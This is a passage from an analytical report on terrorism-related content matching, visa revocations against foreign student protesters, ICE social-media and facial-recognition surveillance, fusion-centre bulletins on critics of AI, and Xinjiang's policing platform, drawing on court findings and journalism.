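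According to GIFCT's page about the database, members can tell one another that they disagree with an entry. But by the end of 2024, only about 2% of the fingerprints had any feedback. Nearly all of it was favourable, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the other 98% had no feedback.

Members also can't see the original image by looking up an entry, because the database holds only fingerprints and labels. They may have to wait until a copy turns up on their own service. The company that submitted the fingerprint may no longer have the original, since privacy laws limit how long it can keep deleted material. That company can withdraw the entry if another member objects, but it doesn't have to.

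Researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, have recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to adopt recommendations during 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology went further in its proposal for Meta's own databases, suggesting that users be able to appeal against the database entry as well as the removal. If GIFCT allowed this, the uploader of the hospital clip could get the mistake corrected for every member at once.

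### European and British law

European Union law gives platforms a strong incentive to match content automatically but doesn't require it. Under a regulation that has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. A platform that persistently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

A person could carry out a single removal order by hand, if someone was on duty. The greater pressure to automate comes from a further duty. Platforms that an authority considers "exposed" to terrorist content must take steps to stop it from spreading, and two removal orders in a year can be enough for a platform to count as exposed. Authorities can't require automated tools, but blocking known material as people upload it is probably the cheapest way for a platform to avoid the orders.

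The regulation exempts material that people share for journalism, research, education or art, or to counter terrorism. A fingerprint doesn't show why someone shared a file, so a platform that relies on matching needs people to apply the exemption. The regulation also requires platforms to keep what they remove for six months, and longer if an authority or court asks. That is enough time for most appeals, but a war crimes investigation may not begin until years later.

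Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has gone further by requiring platforms to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering terrorist content, as well as to remove it quickly once they know about it. Platforms must treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, a much lower standard than criminal courts use. The offences covered include inviting support for a banned organisation, so each new ban widens what platforms have to look for.

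The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also lets Ofcom order a platform to use approved technology to find terrorist content in public posts. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that its codes of practice recommend matching for terrorist content, as they already did for images of child sexual abuse.

The British law also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression. But a company worried about fines has good reason to delete a match without looking at it, because an attack video left online makes the news, while hardly anyone notices a missing clip from Syria.

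## Screening foreign students in the United States for support of terrorism

In March 2025, the US government began arresting foreign students and scholars it accused of supporting terrorism. Two federal trials have since shown in unusual detail how officials chose them. Most of the names came from a website and people checked them, although State Department officials had told reporters that AI would help.

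The arrests followed campus protests over the war in Gaza. Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to deport foreigners who joined what he called "pro-jihadist" protests, and in January 2025 he signed two executive orders. One said that foreigners in the country must not "advocate for, aid, or support" foreign terrorists. The other told federal agencies to look for powers they could use against antisemitism at universities and to recommend ways of monitoring foreign students and staff.

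### Two broad powers

American law already allowed the government to deport foreigners who endorse terrorism or give material support, such as money, to a terrorist group. For the students, officials turned to two broader powers held by the Secretary of State. He can cancel a visa at any time, at his discretion. He can also make a foreigner deportable, even a permanent resident, if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the person's presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The law exempts people from deportation on this ground if their beliefs, statements and associations are lawful, but the Secretary can override the exemption if he personally determines that a "compelling" foreign policy interest is at stake.

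Officials had rarely used the deportation power. When a court asked for earlier examples, the government found four since 1990, and none concerned speech in the United States. One involved a senior Hamas official whom American courts had linked to terrorist attacks, and another involved a man accused of helping to pay for the bombing of cinemas in Jordan.

### From a website to an arrest

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave the work to its investigative branch. In March 2025 the branch's intelligence office received the names of more than 5,000 people involved in protests about Israel, some of them American citizens. At least three-quarters of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles students and professors who it believes promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.

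The office's ordinary units could not handle so many names, so its leaders assembled a "Tiger Team". According to the *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the team's analysts came from units that worked on counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cyber threats, among others. The review therefore took analysts away from work on other threats.

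The team wrote between 100 and 200 reports, covering fewer than 5% of the names, and DHS referred between 10 and 50 people to the State Department. The government can fairly say that most of the names led nowhere, but the small number of reports is not evidence that the analysts had picked out the dangerous people. Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, understood that his analysts should write reports only on people who had protested, because the list was too long for them to cover everyone. DHS also could not deport the citizens on the list.

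Hatch's analysts were supposed to look for anyone "supporting terrorist organizations". The court in the first case, AAUP v. Rubio, found that Hatch had received "no direction or definition" of what this meant. Hatch testified that his analysts only collected indicators, ranging from statements supporting a terrorist leader to donations, and left the judgement to others.

The officials who made that judgement had little more to guide them. John Armstrong, the State Department's most senior consular official, received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called a "common understanding". He testified that a call for an arms embargo on Israel could count as support for terrorism, and that in his opinion a call to limit military aid could too. According to his department's website, criticism of Israel is not antisemitic if it resembles criticism of any other country.

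Each official also relied heavily on the one before. According to the plaintiffs' account of the trial in the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026), the DHS official who signed the referrals approved every one that reached him. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio made Georgetown University scholar Badar Khan Suri deportable, he wrote that he was deferring to DHS. Armstrong had told Rubio that the State Department had found no further public information about Khan Suri's alleged antisemitism. An accusation on an anonymous website could therefore look better supported at each stage as it passed from a report to a referral letter to a memo, even if no one had found new evidence for it.

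The process could also go from report to arrest in two days. Analysts finished their report on Mahmoud Khalil, a recent Columbia University graduate and a permanent resident, on 6 March 2025. DHS referred him to the State Department the next day. On 8 March Armstrong recommended making him deportable, Rubio agreed, and agents arrested him that night.

None of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for a terrorist group, though some contained more than opinions about Israel. Khalil's referral letter said that a protest he joined had included Hamas flyers, and Armstrong's memo on Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia student, cited reports that he had shouted at Jewish bystanders through a megaphone. Harassing Jewish students would be a good reason for a university or the police to investigate. But in both cases, Armstrong recorded that DHS had identified no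 other ground for deportation, including material support.

### Rümeysa Öztürk's op-ed

The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, shows how little evidence was needed. In March 2024 she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university for rejecting student resolutions that asked it to recognise a genocide in Gaza and sell its investments in Israeli companies.

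In a report on her dated 17 March 2025, DHS analysts found no criminal history. They attached the article and a Canary Mission post about her "anti-Israel activism", and tried to connect her with a pro-Palestinian student group that Tufts had suspended partly over signs showing weapons. They could not find pictures matching the signs. The referral letter did not claim a direct connection between her and the group, but said that her "associations" might indicate support for a terrorist organisation.

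A State Department official wrote in a memo of 21 March that DHS had provided no evidence that Öztürk had done anything antisemitic or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. The memo added that Armstrong could still cancel her visa at his discretion. The American Association of University Professors reports that Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the cancellation. Armstrong later testified that he based his decision mainly on her protests against Tufts' relationship with Israel and her part in the article.

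Agents arrested her outside her home four days later and took her to a detention centre in Louisiana, where she stayed until a court ordered her release on 9 May. The government kept trying to deport her until April 2026, when she decided to return to Turkey.

### What is known about the use of AI

Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) gave the first public account of the "Catch and Revoke" programme. Senior State Department officials said the programme would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The department defended it to the Washington Examiner, saying that people who support foreign terrorist organisations threaten national security.

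The programme certainly existed, since the department's own guidance used its name. But the findings in the two decided cases describe a list, a team of analysts and a series of memos, and do not connect AI with any of the arrests.

The Tiger Team's work led to at most about 50 referrals, yet on 27 March 2025 Rubio said he might already have cancelled more than 300 visas. That leaves many of the cancellations unexplained. According to the American Association of University Professors, Rubio suggested that most were related to pro-Palestinian protests. Software may have identified some of the other students, or consular officers may have found them another way.

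Three unions with many members at universities make a stronger claim in a separate lawsuit against the State Department and DHS. The United Automobile Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed jointly with the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers in May, alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes. The unions want the court to declare the programme unlawful and stop it. They have yet to prove their allegations about the software.

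Disclosures since the Axios report have added little about how any such tools work. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists a $30 million award to the software company Palantir in April 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance platform for the immigration enforcement agency. The award shows that the government was buying software, but not that it used the software to judge students' opinions. The findings in the decided cases do not identify a model used for Catch and Revoke, its instructions or its error rate.

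The software's instructions would matter most, because an overbroad definition of support for terrorism can make a tool look accurate. Suppose software reviews 50,000 students' accounts, misses 10% of the cases it is looking for and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Ten of the students have given money to Hamas, and 5,000 have harshly criticised Israel. If the software looks for donors, it finds nine and wrongly flags about 500 other students, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. If it looks for harsh critics, it flags 4,500 of them and 450 other students, so about 91% of its flags count as correct, even though harsh criticism of Israel is not in itself support for terrorism.

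| What the software counts as support for terrorism | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving money to Hamas | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Harsh criticism of Israel | 4,500 | 450 | 91% |

An engineer who saw only the last column would prefer the second tool. It flags nearly ten times as many people, and at most ten of them have given Hamas any money.

### Guests and foreign policy

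The government's main argument was that a visa is a privilege. Rubio said he cancelled a visa if officials would not have issued it knowing what they now knew. An embassy can refuse a visa for many reasons, including an applicant's political views, and he saw no reason to apply a different standard to people already in the country. He said he would not cancel a visa over a complaint about paper straws, but would cancel the visas of people who aligned themselves with groups behind disruptive and criminal protests.

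The Supreme Court has given this argument some support. In Harisiades v. Shaughnessy (1952), it allowed the government to deport former members of the Communist Party, and in Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), it let officials keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. But in Bridges v. Wixon (1945), it said that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech and of the press. The students already lived in the country, so they were in a stronger position than someone asking to enter.

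The comparison with guests is also less convincing for Khalil and Mahdawi, who were permanent residents. A senior DHS official said on the radio, in defense of Khalil's arrest, that the Secretary of State could review his visa at any point, though Khalil had a green card.

Rubio's second argument was about foreign policy. He wrote that Khalil's presence undermined American efforts to fight antisemitism around the world and to protect Jewish students from harassment. He also wrote that protests like the ones Mahdawi led might harm the peace process in Gaza by reinforcing antisemitism in the region. Protecting Jewish students is a legitimate aim, and threats against them are not protected speech. But the claim about the peace process would be hard to test, and an official could say much the same about almost any prominent protest over a foreign conflict.

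The government soon applied its argument about guests to other subjects. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the deputy secretary of state invited the public to send him foreigners' comments that made light of it. The State Department then announced that it had cancelled six visas. One belonged to an Argentine who had said that Kirk spent his life spreading racist rhetoric and deserved to burn in hell. Some of the other comments welcomed his death. Many people would find that repugnant, but approving of a past killing is very different from planning one.

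Officials denied that they were punishing opinions. Armstrong testified that the State Department had no "ideological deportation policy" and did not cancel visas over protected speech. An official at DHS said he had never heard of such a policy in more than 20 years there.

### AAUP v. Rubio

The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025. Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts heard 15 witnesses over nine days that July and ruled on 30 September that the government had violated the First Amendment. He also found that it had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars agencies from acting arbitrarily.

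Young agreed that no written policy of ideological deportation existed, but found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had intended "to target a few for speaking out" and frighten others into silence. He based this on their many public statements, the use of anonymous lists of protesters, and the way officials at every level treated protests and articles as support for terrorism. He thought the junior officials were professional and apparently well-intentioned, but found almost no evidence that any of them had seriously questioned whether political speech could count as support for terrorism.

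In January 2026 Young declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He did not issue the injunction the associations wanted, which would have ordered the government to stop. He added a "remedial sanction", which the associations had not requested and do not defend, to protect their noncitizen members from retaliation. The appeals court suspended the sanction in April while it considers the case.

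Both sides appealed. The associations still want an injunction because the government, which denies ever having had a policy, can say that setting it aside changes nothing. The government filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026).

### Stanford Daily v. Rubio

Young had ruled on how officials used their powers, but in August 2025 Stanford University's student newspaper and "Jane Doe", an anonymous former student at another university, sued to challenge the powers themselves. The government's lawyers did not dispute Young's findings of fact, so Judge Noël Wise could rely on them without hearing the witnesses again.

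During the trial, a government lawyer said that commenting on a peace deal under negotiation abroad might affect important foreign policy interests. The newspaper's lawyer replied that a foreign student could then face deportation for an editorial criticising the proposed deal with Iran, and the government did not deny it. Students would have to wait until someone was arrested to learn which subjects were dangerous. The government answered that the Constitution required nothing more definite in such cases.

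On 28 August 2026 Wise ruled that both powers violate the First Amendment when officials use them against protected speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*, she also found that, when applied to such speech, they are too vague to meet the Fifth Amendment's due process requirement. The government can still use both powers against people for other conduct, such as financing a bombing.

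Wise issued a declaration but no injunction. Under immigration law, only the Supreme Court can block the deportation power by injunction, and she thought her declaration made it unnecessary to decide whether to issue one for visas. A declaration is weaker than an injunction because officials who ignore it are not automatically in contempt of court. The government appealed in October, and the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly. The appeal was still pending in November.

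### How strong is the evidence of silence?

The government agreed to the facts in the Stanford case, including the newspaper's account of who had censored themselves and why. Many of the newspaper's noncitizen writers refused to cover pro-Palestinian protests. An editor resigned, others asked the newspaper to take down their articles, and foreign students largely stopped speaking to its reporters. One student decided not to publish an article about a vigil where Jewish and Palestinian families mourned together.

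Jane Doe, who had a profile on Canary Mission, deleted her main social media account and stopped going to protests. She still showed support for Palestinians in public only by wearing earrings with a Palestinian symbol, the watermelon, which she could take off quickly.

Young heard similar testimony and believed it. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent resident, had stopped signing open letters and attending protests and given up research projects related to Palestine. The law protected all of this activity, and the chilling effect extended to reporting and scholarship as well as protest.

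This is strong evidence that people silenced themselves because they feared deportation, but much weaker evidence of how many did, because the plaintiffs chose whose experiences to present and nobody surveyed foreign students in general. The Middle East Studies Association expected to end the year with about 10% fewer members than it had forecast, but that shortfall could have other causes, such as tighter university budgets.

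The evidence also does not isolate the effect of AI. Jane Doe and the newspaper's staff were reacting to arrests and officials' threats, and would have had reason to worry even without the software. The United Automobile Workers and the other unions do blame online surveillance for members deleting accounts, leaving leadership roles and avoiding union elections, but no court has yet tested that claim the way Young tested Al-Ali's testimony.

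Both judges found the professors' fears reasonable enough for the plaintiffs to sue. The government had called those fears subjective and unreasonable, since nobody had taken action against the professors. The Tiger Team had referred very few people, so the risk to any one person may have been small. But the penalty was severe, and because support for terrorism was undefined, a cautious student had to avoid the whole subject.

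### Which failure the courts found

Young found that the targeting was deliberate. This is usually hard to prove, but senior officials had announced their aims in public and the trial revealed their internal memos. In ruling on vagueness, Wise also identified an overbroad definition in the law itself. The lack of a definition made the targeting easier, because analysts who believed they were looking for supporters of terrorism could refer critics of Israel without anyone telling them to look for critics.

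Neither ruling depended on classification errors. Öztürk's case comes closest to involving one, since the State Department wrote in a memo that it had found no evidence that she supported a terrorist organisation. But Armstrong had that memo when he cancelled her visa, so more accurate software would not have protected her.

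## American monitoring of protesters and critics as possible terrorists

The US government can investigate protesting citizens as possible terrorists, though it can't deport them. A presidential memorandum of September 2025 widened the grounds for these investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, has also bought more software for reading social media. In cases where the record shows who did what, people decided whom to call terrorists, and software helped identify them.

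### What NSPM-7 counts as a warning sign

President Trump signed the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (NSPM-7, 2025) two weeks after the murder of Charlie Kirk. It describes a campaign of violence by self-described anti-fascists and lists "common threads" in their motives, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. These are all opinions, and under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* even support for overthrowing the government is lawful until it becomes incitement.

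Federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate the public or coerce the government. NSPM-7 uses this definition in allowing the attorney general to recommend groups for designation as terrorist organisations. But its list of terrorism priorities also includes politically motivated trespass, civil disorder and organised doxing (publishing people's private details so that others will harass them). A lobby sit-in at a federal building is trespass, but it rarely endangers anyone's life.

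The memorandum makes its case by citing Kirk's murder, the 2024 killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on Trump's life, an attempt on a Supreme Court justice's life, and a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas the day before Trump signed it. It argues that organised networks are behind such violence, so investigators should find the organisers and funders before more people are killed.

These attacks happened, and police need to act before the next shooting. The claim about networks is weaker. In their brief for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian thought the most persistent danger came from individuals and small cells outside any formal organisation, and a search for funders would find little behind someone acting alone. The memorandum also reports a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on ICE officers but doesn't give the number of attacks in either period, and a rise that large can easily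 happen when the starting number is small.

The listed motives are also almost entirely left-wing. The memorandum doesn't mention the Buffalo supermarket massacre or the murder in June 2025 of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state legislator in Minnesota. Investigators who searched only for these motives would miss much of the violence from the right.

Indicators based on opinions would also have very low precision. Suppose 500 Americans are preparing attacks of the kind Trump described, and all of them dislike capitalism, as do 30 million other people. Then about one in 60,000 people who dislike capitalism is preparing an attack. The White House can fairly reply that NSPM-7 directs investigators to pursue violence rather than opinions, and to follow existing law. But it also orders the attorney general to identify the "recurrent motivations" of violent groups in order to find "potential violent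 activity", and using motivations that way turns opinions into indicators of violence.

NSPM-7 also directs the Treasury and the tax authorities to look for the money behind political violence. The ACLU of Maine complained in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) that Trump had in effect added charities, their donors and activists to his list of the "enemy within".

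### From the White House to local police

NSPM-7 gives most of the work to Joint Terrorism Task Forces, FBI-led teams that include local police. They must investigate recruiters and funders as well as attackers, and they can ask other police forces for help. The memorandum also promises local police grants for detecting domestic terrorism.

Monitoring also happens through fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. Most opened after September 11. *Local Cops Echo Trump's "Terrorist Org" Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) describes a bulletin from the Southeast Florida Fusion Center, part of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office. The centre issued it about a month after a separate Trump order had declared antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, a terrorist organisation. In it, the centre called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group,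 antifa's "legal representative". It also warned that antifa used zines to recruit sympathisers, and that inflatable animal costumes were propaganda meant to soften its image.

There is no sign that software chose these examples. Analysts had adopted a definition from Washington and searched for things that matched it, partly on right-wing social media accounts. An officer who reads such a bulletin may see a lawyer at a protest as a member of a terrorist network.

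Brendan McQuade, who studies fusion centres, told Sledge that the centre was responding to incentives Trump had created. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues more broadly that a presidential order has turned the whole system of police cooperation against the administration's opponents. The White House told Sledge that NSPM-7 concerns people and groups engaged in organised political violence. The Miami-Dade bulletin is good evidence that the president's language reached at least one of the roughly 80 centres, but little can be inferred about the rest from one bulletin.

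### Counting hostile posts

In early 2025, well before NSPM-7, ICE asked companies to bid for a contract to monitor threats against its leaders, staff and buildings, saying that such threats had increased. According to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025), ICE also wanted a weekly count of "negative references" to itself on social media.

It also wanted the contractor to look for signs that people making threats had a "proclivity for violence". These could include "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies", a phrase that could cover someone who felt sorry for a rioter. When the system flagged someone, the contractor would try to supply a photograph, a workplace, and the names of relatives and associates. The request was nearly identical to one from 2020, which had led to a $5.5 million contract, so the idea predated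 Trump's second term.

Counting negative references requires sentiment analysis, which is software that measures tone. It first finds posts that mention the agency and discards unrelated ones, such as those about hockey or frozen roads. It then labels each remaining post as positive, neutral or negative. The simplest method assigns points to certain words and adds them up. For example, "hate" and "cruel" might score −3 each, "disgrace" −2, "lovely" +3, and all other words zero.

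| Post | Score | Label | Is it a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate ICE. What it did to my neighbour was cruel and a disgrace." | −8 | Negative | No |
| "ICE arrested six people in Lewiston today." | 0 | Neutral | No |
| "Lovely house the ICE director has. I'll be waiting there tonight with a rifle." | +3 | Positive | Yes |

Newer models learn tone from labelled examples and handle sarcasm better, so they would probably label the third post negative, like the first. But tone only indicates what someone thinks of ICE, and people think badly of it for many reasons, such as a raid on their street or a cousin in detention. Hardly any of them mean to attack anyone, and someone seriously planning an attack has a good reason not to post about it.

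A weekly total of posts is less intrusive than a list of names, and a sudden rise might warn a field office to expect a crowd. But the software has to label individual posts before it can count them, so an agency that can get the total can probably get the posts too. The next step was to judge who was prone to violence. ICE left this largely to the contractor, and mentioned only "psychological profiles" and the "social and behavioral sciences" as methods.

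### Zignal and ZeroFox

A $5.7 million contract made public in September 2025 gives ICE five years' use of software from Zignal Labs. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that Zignal advertises that it can analyse more than eight billion posts a day and send its clients "curated detection feeds". At that volume, wrongly flagging one post in a million would produce 8,000 wrong flags a day.

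The buyer was Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE whose analysts had written the reports on foreign students. According to ICE's forecast of the purchase, which appears in HigherGov's *Zignal* (2025), HSI wanted better open-source research and location data. The forecast doesn't mention protesters or specify what HSI would search for. An analyst could use the same licence for a feed about fentanyl dealers or one about protest organisers by changing the search terms.

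In July 2026 DHS signed a $15 million contract with another company, ZeroFox, to supply software to HSI's intelligence office, which had assembled the Tiger Team. The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm* quotes a leaked email in which ICE's acting director told staff that ZeroFox would help protect them and their families from doxing. One ICE official feared that the agency could use the software to find whistleblowers, but offered no evidence that it had done so.

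Protecting officers' families from harassment is a legitimate aim, but DHS officials have also described filming agents and posting the videos as doxing. If ICE sets up the software with that definition, it will flag people for recording arrests in public. The company and the agency did not answer The Intercept's questions about how the system will work.

In 2015, during the unrest in Baltimore after Freddie Gray's death, ZeroFox offered the city its services for free and sent the police a list of "threat actors" that classified peaceful Black Lives Matter organisers as physical threats. The company's founders later said that the classifications probably reflected how many followers the organisers had, and that "physical" meant only that they were active in real life and not just online.

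If that explanation is right, ZeroFox measured influence and called it a threat. The flags may even have been correct by the company's own unusual definition. But a police officer who read the words "physical" and "threat" next to someone's name had no way of knowing that they meant the person was popular and active offline.

### Hilton v. Noem

In January 2026 ICE sent teams of agents to Maine for what it called Operation Catch of the Day. Residents came out to film the arrests, and two of them, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, sued the following month. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) summarises their account, part of which they had on video.

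Fagan was filming from several car lengths away when one agent appeared to film her face and another her number plate. When she asked why, the second agent answered, "Cause we have a nice little database", and told her she was now "considered a domestic terrorist". Two days earlier, in a Home Depot car park, Hilton had stopped when agents told her not to come closer. An agent told her that if she kept coming to things like this, she would be on a "domestic terrorist watchlist", and that agents would come to her house that night.

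According to the complaint, ICE agents carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with about 200 million images in government databases. DHS stores the photographs and their locations for fifteen years in the Automated Targeting System, which it also uses to assess travellers. A second app reads a number plate and can return the owner's address, associates and social media activity, and alert agents the next time a camera records the car. Agents decide whom to photograph and what to do with the name that the software supplies within moments.

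The government told the court that the agents had violated DHS policy by making "empty threats." Officials swore that ICE and HSI had searched their databases and found that nobody had entered either woman's information. DHS has repeatedly denied running any database of domestic terrorists. According to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that if the denials were true, agents were lying to people to frighten them.

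On 23 March Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) gives two of his reasons. He had seen no evidence that the alleged database existed, and ICE had disavowed the agents' conduct and told them not to repeat it. He thought the case raised serious constitutional issues that deserved a slower hearing.

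The denials were narrower than they sounded. In April, Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, wrote to members of Congress that ICE had no database of protesters. He added that it does collect personal and biometric details of people it believes may be breaking the law or supporting those who do, and keeps these as official records even when it arrests nobody. Joffe-Block (2026) first reported the letter in *ICE denies having a protester database*. ICE already has several large databases, so it doesn't need a separate one to keep records on protesters.

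DHS policy forbids keeping records of how citizens use their First Amendment rights, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. The policy's reach therefore depends on what officials consider a crime. At a hearing in June, Markwayne Mullin, who had replaced Kristi Noem as Secretary of Homeland Security, promised to find and arrest people who assaulted his officers, including those who "verbally assault" them.

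The case of Carly Williams and Xenia Pantos, a married couple who joined the lawsuit in April, shows how such a record can affect people. In January, Pantos stopped for a few minutes in Williams's car to watch agents in Portland. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS called Williams and told her that people who did that kind of thing were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. In March, a border officer held the couple for about an hour as they drove back from Quebec. They were in Pantos's car, but one of his first questions was about Williams's.

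The plaintiffs have since questioned agents under oath and obtained internal documents. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, their lawyers say that the agent who phoned Williams had also created an investigative record on her, and that this record caused the border stop. The public version blacks out the label he gave her. He tried and failed to create a record on Hilton, which would explain why the search for her name found nothing. He created records on other people who had been watching the same arrest, and described them as "professional protestors".

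The motion also challenges the claim that a few agents had acted on their own. Some agents had led observers who were following them by car to the observers' own homes. When one team reported that observers were following it, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." A witness for DHS testified that agents were allowed to do this, and that threatening someone with a domestic terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

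This is one side's account, and the evidence it cites covers two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. Outsiders can't easily check the account because much of the court record is sealed or heavily redacted. The Portland Press Herald asked the court on 23 October to open the record, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026). Still, the quoted testimony comes from the government's witness, and it is hard to reconcile with what the government told Woodcock in March.

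The plaintiffs want the court to remove the label from Williams's records and to bar agents in Maine from threatening them with watchlists or leading them to their own homes. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists filings up to 16 October and no decision on either request. Williams and Pantos have stopped observing ICE, and Hilton and Fagan do less of it or take precautions.

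If the plaintiffs are right, the targeting was deliberate. None of them claims that software mistook them for someone else. The software let agents put a name and address to a stranger with a phone faster than an officer in a car park could have twenty years ago.

### Opponents of AI data centres

Fusion centres have also turned their attention to people who object to AI. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, inside the Philadelphia Police Department, warned in a bulletin to police across the country that domestic extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

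The terrorism warning relied mostly on news reports and social media posts. One unnamed user had expressed a wish to "burn down" data centres, which at least deserved a closer look. The analysts also cited a Facebook meme and joking references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, but acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack anything in the Philadelphia area. It isn't clear whether software picked out the posts or someone searched for them by hand, but the analysts chose to include them.

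They had some reason to worry about violence. Theodore Kaczynski, who hated modern technology, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and the Earth Liberation Front set fire to buildings in the 1990s and 2000s. In April 2026, four months after the bulletin, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors said he then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reported finding a list of AI executives' names and home addresses.

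The Philadelphia analysts were right that opposition to AI could turn violent, but their indicators would have done little to prevent these attacks. Both were on people's homes, and a disruptive protest at a planning meeting gives the police almost no indication of who might fire a gun at a councillor's house. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Some leading AI researchers think this is a real possibility, so a search for that opinion would flag them as well. The list of home addresses was much better evidence of danger, but the police found it only afterwards.

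### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

The US government gives special protection to industries it considers critical infrastructure, including dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, called on the president to add AI to them. It argued that AI has become a new category of its own because almost every other critical sector now relies on it. This argument is reasonable, because if hospitals and banks depend on a few companies' models, a successful attack on one company could interrupt services in all of them.

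Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, argues instead that the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics, and would make it easier for AI companies and federal agencies to exchange information about American citizens. The surveillance claim rests partly on unnamed sources, so readers can't judge how much those people know or what they stand to gain. Easier exchange of information could also lead companies to report network break-ins sooner.

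The history of fusion centres supports his concern better than the anonymous sources do. Fusion centres have issued warnings about opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included anti-fracking activists. Police already had the power to investigate sabotage in all of these cases, but the information they received was about people who disliked a project.

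Much therefore depends on what AI companies would be allowed to report. Hospitals and banks that rely on AI would benefit from early warning of hacking, sabotage and technical faults. Boguslaw mentions recent outages in banking and aviation that watching protesters would not have prevented, since they reportedly came from hasty patches for software weaknesses that AI had discovered.

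## Does threat detection keep rulers in power? Evidence from China and from formal models

The people whom ICE agents photographed in Maine could sue, and a judge made the government answer them, but nobody in Xinjiang has that option. Police in this region of north-western China, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. Its flags have led to many people being held in detention camps. Xinjiang is a good case for studying whether threat detection keeps rulers in power because the government used it on a whole population with almost no restraints.

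### What raised a flag in Xinjiang

The platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, identity cards, vehicles, petrol stations and electricity meters. Officials use a mobile app to add more data, including details such as a person's height in centimetres, and to receive orders to investigate people. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it.

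Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) lists 36 "person types" that the app flagged for officials' attention. A few, such as people who know how to make explosives, have an obvious connection with violence, but most do not. The others include people who had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", returned from abroad, given up their smartphones or used an unusual amount of electricity. Another type covered people who kept away from their neighbours and seldom used the front door. The app also treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

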